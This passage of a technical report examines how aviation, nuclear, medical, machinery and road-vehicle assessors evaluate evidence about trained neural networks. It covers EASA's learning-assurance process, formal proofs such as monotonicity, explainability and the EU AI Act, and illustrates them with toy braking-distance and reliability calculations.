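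In a conventional program, the requirement "show no estimate if the water is deeper than 10 mm" might become a single line of code, and a reviewer can compare the two. The toy runway network has no such line for the rule that more water never shortens the distance. The weight of −100 that takes effect at 6 mm serves no requirement, but deleting it would make the estimates at 8 and 10 mm wrong. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as they do for conventional systems.

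Test coverage is also much less meaningful for a neural network. At level A, the tests have to execute every statement, take every decision both ways, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the program for the toy network decides, for each of the four units, whether its input is above zero. On a dry runway all four units are off, and with 10 mm of water all four are on, so two tests satisfy the strictest coverage rule. The network passes both, but its answer is still 100 m short with 7 mm of water. Coverage works for ordinary software because the code determines the behaviour, whereas a network's behaviour is in its numbers, which a short loop of code applies.

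DO-333, a supplement to the conventional software standard DO-178C, allows developers to replace some tests with formal analysis if they can show that the method is sound. A proof about a network can serve a similar purpose. However, ordinary software has a full set of requirements, and other evidence covers each one that the proof does not, whereas much of a network's intended behaviour may be defined only by examples.

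### The W-shaped process

EASA ran two projects on this problem from 2019 to 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software using neural networks. The first studied a network that guides landings from camera images and proposed a new development process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which filled in the later steps of that process using a network that looks for other aircraft.

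Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching checks going up the right. The new process adds a second dip for learning, which turns the V into a W. For a braking-distance network, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Requirements: the engineers state the operating domain, the accuracy they need and any properties, such as monotonicity.
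2. Data management: they collect and label separate sets of examples for training, validation and testing.
3. Learning process management: before training, they choose which network designs to try, how to measure error and how to pick the best candidate.
4. Training: they train the candidates and choose one.
5. Learning process verification: they run the chosen network on the test data, estimate how well it will do on new inputs, and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
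6. Implementation: they convert the network for the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification: they check the converted network's accuracy, running time and use of memory.
8. Independent data and learning verification: they confirm that the data matched the requirements and that the project used them correctly throughout.

Checks of the system's original requirements then follow, as in the V. EASA calls the evidence from the added steps learning assurance.

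Cima and colleagues warn that in step 5, developers must carefully control any comparison of networks on the test data. If they train twenty networks and keep the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck, so it overestimates how well the network will perform on new inputs.

A proof of monotonicity could come at step 5 or step 7, and the difference matters. Take another invented network for the runway:

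f(d) = 1000 + 40.4·ReLU(d) − 20.6·ReLU(d − 6) − 19.6·ReLU(d − 8)

Above 8 mm its slope is 40.4 − 20.6 − 19.6 = 0.2, so the estimate still rises slightly with water depth, and a verifier would prove the rule. If the aircraft's computer can store only whole-number weights, they become 40, −21 and −20, the slope becomes −1, and the estimate falls as depth increases. The proof from step 5 was correct for the original network, but the aircraft runs the converted one. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion. An applicant can either run the verifier again on the converted file or use a design whose guarantee still holds after conversion. Sign-constrained weights provide such a guarantee, because rounding to the nearest whole number never turns a positive weight negative.

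The W-shaped process is more useful for showing where evidence belongs than for deciding how much evidence is enough. Cima and colleagues report that the two projects investigated every step, but that does not mean each step has an accepted method. The report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future certification.

### Levels of AI and the strength of evidence

EASA sorts applications by how the work is shared between the system and the person using it. The descriptions below follow EASA's 2026 paper, and the braking examples are illustrations:

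| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct contact with the end user and no link to a decision | Sorting braking records after flights |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Showing pilots an estimate before landing |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under a person's oversight | Setting the brakes while a pilot watches |
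| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Braking an aircraft with no pilot |

These levels measure a system's authority, which is different from the danger its errors pose. An estimate that only advises the pilots is at Level 1, but an error of 100 m could still put the aircraft off the end of the runway if they have no other figure to compare it with. EASA therefore also uses safety impact as a criterion, as it explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry. In its 2026 paper, the agency also ties the amount of evidence to the degree of reliance on the system, and warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. That position is right, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice.

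Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, and none before 2050 for Level 3 systems that a person cannot override. Applicants should probably not plan around those dates. EASA published guidance for Level 2 in 2024 and proposed guidance for Level 3 in 2026.

### Learning assurance and the place of formal methods

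The 2024 guidance, Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, sets objectives, which are things an applicant has to show. In places it also suggests "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of showing them that EASA expects to accept. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance. It can still apply them to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, which formally records how one applicant will deal with a question that the general rules leave open.

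Authorities assess the trained network mainly for generalisation and robustness. A network generalises if it does as well on new inputs from the operating domain as on the test data. It is robust if it still behaves acceptably when inputs are noisy, unusual or close to a limit. Applicants also have to show that their data are complete and representative. Proofs support some of these properties better than others. A local stability proof, like those for the Airbus maintenance networks, is direct evidence of robustness around the points checked. A monotonicity proof shows that one part of the intended behaviour holds throughout the domain. Neither proof shows whether the data resemble real landings.

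EASA does not treat formal methods as the standard route to approval. Its ForMuLA project with Collins concluded that these methods could support some objectives but needed to handle more inputs. A broader two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for practical means of compliance with European research funding. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the project's final report. They worked on generalisation, data quality and robustness, and a verifier can address only part of that work.

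This emphasis on data is understandable because both Daedalean projects concerned camera images, for which the evidence has to be largely statistical, as it does for the pedestrian detector. For a braking estimator with 15 inputs and a validated physics model, the same emphasis would give too little weight to proof. An applicant with such a component would do well to propose formal evidence before the authority settles on a test campaign.

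The applicant also has to decide how far to trust the verifier. In conventional projects, developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its job. EASA's 2026 paper similarly proposes that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

If EASA assessed network verifiers in this way, a bare verdict of "proved" would cause difficulty, though counterexamples would not. To rely on such a verdict, the applicant could qualify the whole verifier, but that would be a lot of work for a large piece of research software that changes every year. If the verifier wrote out its proofs, the applicant would need to qualify only the proof checker.

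### Explanations for developers and for crews

When the second Daedalean project began, nobody had settled what explanations were for. Cima and colleagues note that different groups use "explainability" and "interpretability" with different and sometimes conflicting meanings. They set out to survey existing techniques and identify gaps in learning assurance that the techniques could fill, "if any". This was a sensible start because it did not assume that explanations had to be part of the evidence.

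Issue 2 of the Concept Paper divides explainability into two parts. "Development & post-ops AI explainability", which comes under AI assurance alongside learning assurance, is for people who examine the system before or after use, such as developers, assessors and accident investigators. "AI operational explainability", which comes under human factors, is for the pilot or controller using the system. Each part takes up about eight pages, compared with about 38 for learning assurance.

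The split is a good one because developers, pilots and investigators need different information. To find the fault in the toy network, a developer needs the pair of depths at which its estimate falls, 6 and 7 mm. A pilot on final approach couldn't use those depths, but would be helped a great deal by the message "no estimate: water deeper than 10 mm", although a developer would learn almost nothing from it. An investigator needs a record of the inputs, the output and the version of the network at the time of the incident.

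EASA also counts much more than heatmaps as explanation. In the 2026 paper, explanation covers the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limits, assumptions and outputs. An applicant could provide a good part of this without any attribution method, by stating the operating domain clearly and adding a monitor that alerts the crew when conditions fall outside it.

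EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators, here the crew, understand the system's limitations and can step in safely. This is a claim about what people will do, so evidence about the network alone cannot support it. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An applicant could answer with a trial in which the system gives pilots wrong estimates under realistic time pressure, but pilots' opinions of the display would not answer the question.

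The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-related use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, which is hard to disagree with. But people can track a system's steps without understanding its behaviour, as the readable rules of expert systems showed. If the association's concern is unexpected behaviour, a proof that rules out a particular dangerous behaviour addresses it better than a readable trace.

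EASA's Issue 2 is more modestly worded and lists among its challenges "coping with limits to human comprehension" of how a learned component behaves. EASA accepts that people will not fully understand some networks and asks what other evidence can make up for that gap.

### From guidance to proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published draft rules for comment as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Aviation has its own safety law, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft through aviation rules.

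EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the proposal on Issue 2 and divides the work into a general framework, accepted ways of complying with it, and adaptations for individual parts of aviation. The most obvious change since CoDANN II is in legal status. That research report disclaimed any influence on certification, but it led to guidance that EASA could apply project by project, and then to draft specifications for the whole of aviation.

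The proposal also has two limits. EASA told Halldale that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be, and that systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers can still retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process. The ban on learning in operation removes Kurd and Kelly's worry about networks that change in service. It also makes proofs practical, because a proof covers one fixed set of weights. The applicant has to repeat the proof for every new version, which is easy if the verifier needs seconds but a serious burden if it needs thousands of hours, as it did for the wildfire detector's blur rule.

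Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, but on 10 September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA's rulemaking system still listed it as awaiting responses to them. A further proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for particular activities, such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic management. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for this proposal, but it was still to come in September. The maker of a braking estimator needs it most, because general specifications do not settle what evidence an aircraft certification project must deliver. EASA's current phase of work runs to 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia.

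Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3 systems, including operations with no user present. Operational explanations are then of no use to anyone at the time, so an applicant would have to rely more on proofs, monitors and records for later investigation.

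Adding symbolic AI is a partial return to the expert systems that first offered explanations. EASA had already noted in Issue 2 that some applicants were moving towards knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards.

### The joint standard and the FAA

Industry is writing a more detailed standard that both authorities could use. It has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because it comes from a joint committee formed in 2019 by EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American partner, SAE International. The committee finished a seventh draft in 2025 (Unmanned Airspace, *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*) and took comments on it from August to mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

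The standard is not out yet. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the European half of the committee, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027, along with a report on the gaps that reinforcement learning leaves. Applicants may therefore have the standard for six months before they get the worked use cases.

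The same page could mislead an assessor by attributing "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, in contrast to other avionics software. Training usually involves chance, so two training runs can produce different networks. But once the developers have fixed the weights, an ordinary network on a given computer can return the same output for the same input every time, and the difficulty lies instead in inputs that nobody has tried.

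The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives principles instead of detailed objectives. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It favours introducing AI in steps, using lower-risk applications to gain early experience. It also advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

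That last principle affects how an assessor treats explanations. A supplier might say that a heatmap shows what the network "was looking at" or why it "decided" to raise an alarm. An assessor who avoids such language would ask for a description of the calculation instead, such as "these pixels had the largest gradients". This more exact description makes it obvious how little we can infer from the map about the network's behaviour on other images.

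### What an applicant could claim

Suppose a supplier has corrected its braking network and proved that, for every input in the operating domain, more water on the runway never shortens the estimated stopping distance. The proof includes a margin for rounding. The supplier also has attribution maps for several hundred landings.

Under EASA's guidance, the proof could support the claim that the network meets a stated requirement throughout the domain. To make this claim, the supplier should have written the requirement before training and traced it to the hazard of running off the runway. The record would then lead from the hazard to the requirement, the formal property, the verifier's query, and the verdict on the file installed in the aircraft. This restores some of the traceability that training removed, although it connects the requirement to the network's behaviour instead of to lines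 of code.

Together with the six exact test results, the proof would support the 80 m error limit in the toy example, but alone it would not support a claim that the estimates are accurate. The safety assessment would have to determine whether 80 m is acceptable. If the function is more critical than the new rules initially allow, no proof about the network will make the function eligible.

The attribution maps would support much less. The supplier could present them as development evidence from its search for faults if it tested each suspected fault directly and recorded the result. It could not use them to show that the network responds correctly to water, and it would need a trial with pilots before claiming that the maps help a crew.

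The supplier would have to agree with the FAA on the evidence for its own project, usually through an issue paper, which serves much the same purpose as EASA's Certification Review Item. The proof would have the advantage there too, because it establishes an exact statement about a fixed network, and an assessor can check it without adopting any theory of explanation.

The supplier cannot yet claim compliance with ED-324, although it could use the draft to plan its work. Even after the standard is published, applicants can rely on it as an accepted route to approval only once an authority recognises it, as both EASA and the FAA did with DO-178C. A supplier that needs approval sooner should get the authority's written agreement on the property, the domain and how the verifier's result will be checked before training the final network.

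## How nuclear, medical, machinery and road assessors approach the question

Aviation authorities are writing rules for learned components. Most other assessors still apply general safety law and take their ideas about networks from guidance, trial exercises and commissioned research. A company must obey the law, but it can depart from guidance for good reason and is free to disagree with a research report.

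British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the site operator, which must show that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the safety case. The law does not forbid neural networks or prescribe a particular kind of evidence about them.

### Britain's two-part justification

ONR's guidance on computer-based safety systems describes a two-part justification. For the first part, production excellence, the operator shows that the developers worked to a high standard from the initial specification to the commissioned system. The second part, independent confidence building, is a separate, thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

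In its March 2026 report for ONR, the safety consultancy Adelard expects both parts to apply to systems that contain neural networks and finds both hard to satisfy.

Developers usually demonstrate production excellence by following accepted standards. There is little settled practice for neural networks, and what exists may soon be out of date. Adelard's deeper objection is that training removes the link between requirements and design. It argues that standards work partly because this link lets each stage of development expose faults from the stage before. Without it, a team could follow every recommended step and still end up with the toy runway network.

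As part of independent confidence building, analysts can prove that the code running a network never crashes. Adelard expects that they can do little more than black-box testing on the trained network itself, and this testing cannot cover enough inputs. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software.

Adelard's view seems too pessimistic about small networks with numerical inputs. Adelard discusses proofs about the code but not about the trained function. Sign-constrained weights would be good evidence of production excellence, because the developers chose a design that cannot break the rule. If an independent team ran a verifier on the installed file, it would build confidence in a way that black-box tests cannot. Neither would show that the network is accurate. Adelard's pessimism is better justified for networks that take camera images,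 which are most of what British nuclear operators have brought to ONR so far.

Because Adelard expects so little assurance from the network, it moves the argument to the surrounding system. For each hazard, the operator can make one of three claims:

- The system stays safe whatever the network does, for example because a robot cannot leave its enclosure.
- The network could cause a hazard, but a monitor, another component or a person prevents it.
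- The network could cause a hazard, but it removes larger risks, for example by keeping workers away from radiation.

Explanations could support the second claim if they helped a person to intervene. Adelard doubts that they would, because it thinks current AI cannot meaningfully explain its outputs. It advises designers to show an explanation only if it is correct and the operator can understand it.

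In Adelard's description of how people handle errors, someone suspects a problem, confirms the error, then looks for the cause, limits the harm and corrects the fault. Explanations help with finding the cause, after someone has noticed the error. The most worrying outputs are wrong but plausible, so nobody suspects a problem or looks for its cause.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report, bases its risk ratings partly on how easily people or monitors can detect a failure. If a failure would have a minor effect on safety functions, the rating is low when it is easy to detect and medium when it is not. If the effect would be significant, the ratings are medium and high. The report leaves open whether the written reasoning that some language models produce explains their decisions or is only a trace of the steps. Unlike MYCIN's trace, such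 reasoning may not show what determined the output.

### Weld films and nuclear waste in ONR's sandbox

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a seven-month exercise in which regulators and operators examined proposed uses of networks in detail. They drafted mock safety arguments with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it had limited information, and the report is not a formal regulatory position.

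In one proposal, a network sorts X-ray films of welds into those with and without defects. A second network then flags the defects that need action. A radiographer reviews every film with a flagged defect, but only a sample of the others. The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. Detecting all 29 defects in a test with 29 independent defects would just meet it.

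The target has to apply to the two networks together. If each independently caught 90% of the serious defects, only 81% would reach the radiographer. The other 19% would be among the films that the radiographer only samples. If the radiographer sampled one film in twenty, they would see about one in twenty of those missed defects.

The developers trained and tested these networks only on images with defects, so the tests cannot show how often the networks would flag a sound weld. Sound welds far outnumber defective ones, so checking false alarms could take up most of the radiographer's time even if the false-alarm rate is small.

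In a second proposal, for mixed nuclear waste, a network picks out certain items by sight and a conventional gamma detector then checks how radioactive they are. As ONR describes it, the detector checks only the items that the network has identified, so it is not an independent layer of protection. As with the missed pedestrian, an item that the network misses gets no later check. The network currently detects about 80% of the items it should pick out. The manual process has not sent any waste to the wrong place, so the operators need another way to catch the remaining 20%.

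The third network watches drops of radioactive sludge fall and traces their outlines. Established formulas then calculate how stiff the sludge is, and a qualified person decides how far to fill the storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops in every set of three correctly. If each drop has an independent 80% chance of a correct result, the chance of meeting the target for one set is

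0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Poor lighting could spoil all three results at once, so the real figure might be closer to 80%. The design still has a clear advantage for an assessor, who can check the formulas in the usual way and concentrate on the outlines.

ONR concludes from these cases that a network with one narrow task and fixed weights is easier to validate than a general-purpose system, and that operators should begin with strict controls and relax them only as evidence accumulates. It adds that operators remain legally accountable when a supplier builds the network, so they need to secure access to evidence that the supplier may regard as its intellectual property. In an earlier pilot, ONR advised operators to assume that their existing training data are no longer adequate when they move a network to a new task.

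The regulator and its consultant differ in emphasis on two points. ONR says that not every change to a system requires complete revalidation, while Adelard thinks that any change to the training process probably does. This difference matters less when a verifier can repeat a proof in seconds. ONR also says that showing a system's level of uncertainty helps people trust it to the right degree, but Adelard does not treat a network's confidence score as a reliable probability. An operator who wants to display such scores should test them first.

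### Rules and physics models as a second opinion

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The document is explicitly neither requirements nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of a system does not commit the others.

The three regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They suggest achieving the required integrity through the system's architecture instead, with simple conventional components limiting what the network can do. Their statement is too absolute, since sampling can sometimes put an upper limit on that probability. But showing with 95% confidence that a network fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, which would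 not be possible in many nuclear applications.

The principles classify uses by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. If people can verify an output before anyone acts on it, they need a robust process for verifying it. If there is no time to verify it, either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the consequences if it fails.

A use of AI that seems harmless can still affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which causes more reactor trips and more demands on the reactor's safety systems.

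The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, examined AI explanations through its RegLab project. About 30 regulators, operators and technology specialists met in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They considered a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live data from a power plant. Their main conclusion, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, was that explainable AI is essential for supporting the safety justification, but insufficient alone for applications with high safety implications.

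They were particularly cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they discussed either corroborating the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI for a secondary analysis alongside conventional methods.

Corroboration can be better evidence than an explanation. Suppose a network reports that a water circuit is operating normally, but 100 kilograms of water enter the circuit each minute and only 95 leave, while the tank level stays the same. A mass-balance check reveals the discrepancy even if no one knows how the network reached its answer, whereas a feature attribution would only describe the calculation that missed the leak.

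A network is most useful when it finds something that the rules miss, and the plant would lose that benefit if the physics model had to confirm every alarm. A reasonable compromise is to let the network raise an alarm alone, but require the physics model to confirm the network's result before anyone relaxes a limit. The two should also use different sensors where possible. RegLab collected expert judgement on a hypothetical case and did not test such a system.

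### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. American law requires evidence that a device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It does not generally require the maker to explain each output.

Explanation matters more in deciding which software the FDA regulates at all. Under a 2016 law, software that recommends treatment to a clinician can fall outside the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, even if it produces good heatmaps. A program that suggests a drug from a patient's written record might qualify.

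The exemption relies on clinicians who can review the reasons to notice when those reasons are wrong. The experiment with 457 American clinicians gives some reason to doubt that they will, because image explanations did little to offset a biased model. But it tested a kind of software that the exemption excludes, so the evidence is not conclusive.

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to assess the performance of the person and the AI together, and to consider whether people can interpret the output. Assessing them together is a better test than asking whether an explanation looks sensible, because the result depends on what clinicians do.

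American law also lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan to change a device. The plan must describe the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test them. For a dosing network, the plan could require a verifier to prove that every retrained version stays within the safe dose range. The FDA does not require such a proof, but the proof would make a clear acceptance test.

In Britain, medical device regulations bind manufacturers, and stricter duties to monitor devices in use took effect in June 2025. The MHRA runs AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all predictions, from local ones, which concern an individual case. It describes global explanations as useful to regulators and local ones as more relevant to clinicians. Patients need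 an account they can understand, partly so that they can give informed consent to treatment.

Workshop delegates warned that too much detail could reduce clinicians' confidence and too little could lead to blind trust. But confidence is a poor measure of success, as in the operator studies. The division between global and local explanations is sensible, but a regulator should ask how faithful a global explanation is to the model in the dangerous cases as well as overall.

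### York's patterns for a safety case

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which ONR's sandbox participants studied as an example from another sector. AMLAS divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and part of the safety argument.

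AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system, so every requirement on the network should trace back to one of them. Its verification stage allows both testing and formal proof. For a braking-distance network, developers could use test results for accuracy and a monotonicity proof for the effect of water, and present both as evidence for the requirement that the network never underestimate the distance.

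Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli published an argument pattern for explanations in their 2020 paper *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*. A developer who uses the pattern has to argue that the system provides the right kind of explanation, in the right format and in the right context, which covers the audience, setting and timing.

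In the pneumonia project, for example, the readable rule about asthma was useful to developers who were still choosing a model. A separate explanation for each patient, shown to a busy doctor after deployment, would probably have been much less useful.

The pattern organises an argument but does not supply the evidence for it, such as fidelity measurements or a trial with operators.

### Industrial plant and machinery

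Regulators often treat IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, as good practice, although it is not a law. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, but it contains no method for assessing a trained network. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical manufacturing and other process industries.

Assessors in these industries rely heavily on independent layers of protection. Suppose a plant can accept one burst vessel in 10,000 years, and its relief valve fails once in 100 demands. If the control system lets the pressure rise too high once in ten years, the shutdown system may fail once in ten demands:

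1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per year

This puts the shutdown system at the boundary of level 1. If a network takes over control and lets the pressure rise too high once a year, the shutdown system must fail no more than once in 100 demands, which requires level 2. A network outside the safety system can therefore increase the demands on it, as in the nuclear regulators' turbine example. The calculation assumes that the two protective devices fail independently.

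Under IEC 61511, assessors can credit an ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. A neural network in that system therefore cannot replace much of the conventional protection, however good its test results are.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, applies functional safety to AI. Adelard summarises its three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. The report also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing standards, with additional methods, or not at all. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. These requirements are not law, but a customer can include them in a contract.

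The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Lawyers could dispute whether this phrase covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The regulation also requires autonomous machines to stay within their defined task and movement space. An engineer can often enforce that limit with a fence or a conventional interlock, without proving anything about the network.

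### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. According to Adelard's summary, it addresses hazards from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. Developers use its list of safety-related properties to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The specification suits a pedestrian detector, which can miss someone even when every part works as designed.

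The binding rules for automated driving mostly concern what the vehicle does. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping and binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. One of its requirements concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car enters the lane, exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

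Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 represents braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. At a speed difference of 12 metres per second, the vehicle must avoid the collision if it has more than 1.35 seconds, or about 16 metres, before impact. This applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

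This is an if–then property, but the regulation does not require a proof of it. Authorities instead audit the manufacturer's safety work and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer must report critical incidents in service. A proof about one network would be hard to use because the requirement also covers the cameras, brakes and tyres.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the most direct legal duties about interpretation. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's limits and describe any functions that help to explain its output. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, recognise their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

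The Act does not name an explanation technique or require a mathematical proof. As in aviation, clear statements of the operating domain and error rates could be more useful here than a heatmap. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but this right does not apply to safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply.

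The Act's article on human oversight does not contain the three levels that Adelard attributes to the Act, which range from approval of each decision to general supervision. The terms come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, so an applicant should not treat them as legal categories.

Once the legal duty applies, providers must monitor high-risk systems after sale. The *Post market monitoring guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends processes for doing this, but they are not binding.

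As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply most duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and those on AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028, partly because supporting standards were late. A supplier needs to check the amended text before relying on any of these dates. The Act applies to road vehicles, as it does to aircraft, mainly through the laws for their own sector.

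### The evidence each assessor wants

| Text | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear safety law | Binding | A safety case, in a form the operator can justify |
| Principles of the three nuclear regulators | Neither requirements nor guidance | Simple, independent protection around the AI |
| Adelard's two reports | Commissioned research | Tolerance of failures, independent protection or a net reduction in risk |
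| NEA's RegLab exercise | Expert discussion | Explanations, with corroboration where the stakes are high |
| US medical device law | Binding | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device |
| MHRA's AI Airlock report | Sandbox findings | Explanations suited to each audience |
| AMLAS | University guidance | An argument from hazards to tests or proofs |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Voluntary standards, often treated as good practice | Independent layers with stated failure rates |
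| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | A safety argument based on stated properties |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Audits, vehicle tests and incident reports |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Limits on movement, and outside assessment of some components |
| EU AI Act | Binding in stages | Tests, information for users, human oversight and monitoring |

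None of these texts requires a proof about a trained network. A supplier that has such a proof should therefore use it to meet an existing requirement, such as independent confidence building in Britain or robustness under the AI Act. The supplier will also have to explain the proof to assessors who may never have seen one.

Assessors rely most on independent protection where an accident could be severe, because its value does not depend on understanding the network. This preference is sound, but it can leave the network poorly examined, and such protection is not available for every task. A shutdown system can limit the pressure in a boiler, but no simple device can detect that a network has missed a crack in a weld.

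Operating evidence would help with the weld network, but it takes time to collect. If one weld in 1,000 has a defect that needs action, the operator must process about 29,000 films to encounter 29 such defects. Someone would also have to reread the films the network cleared, because otherwise its misses would go unrecorded.
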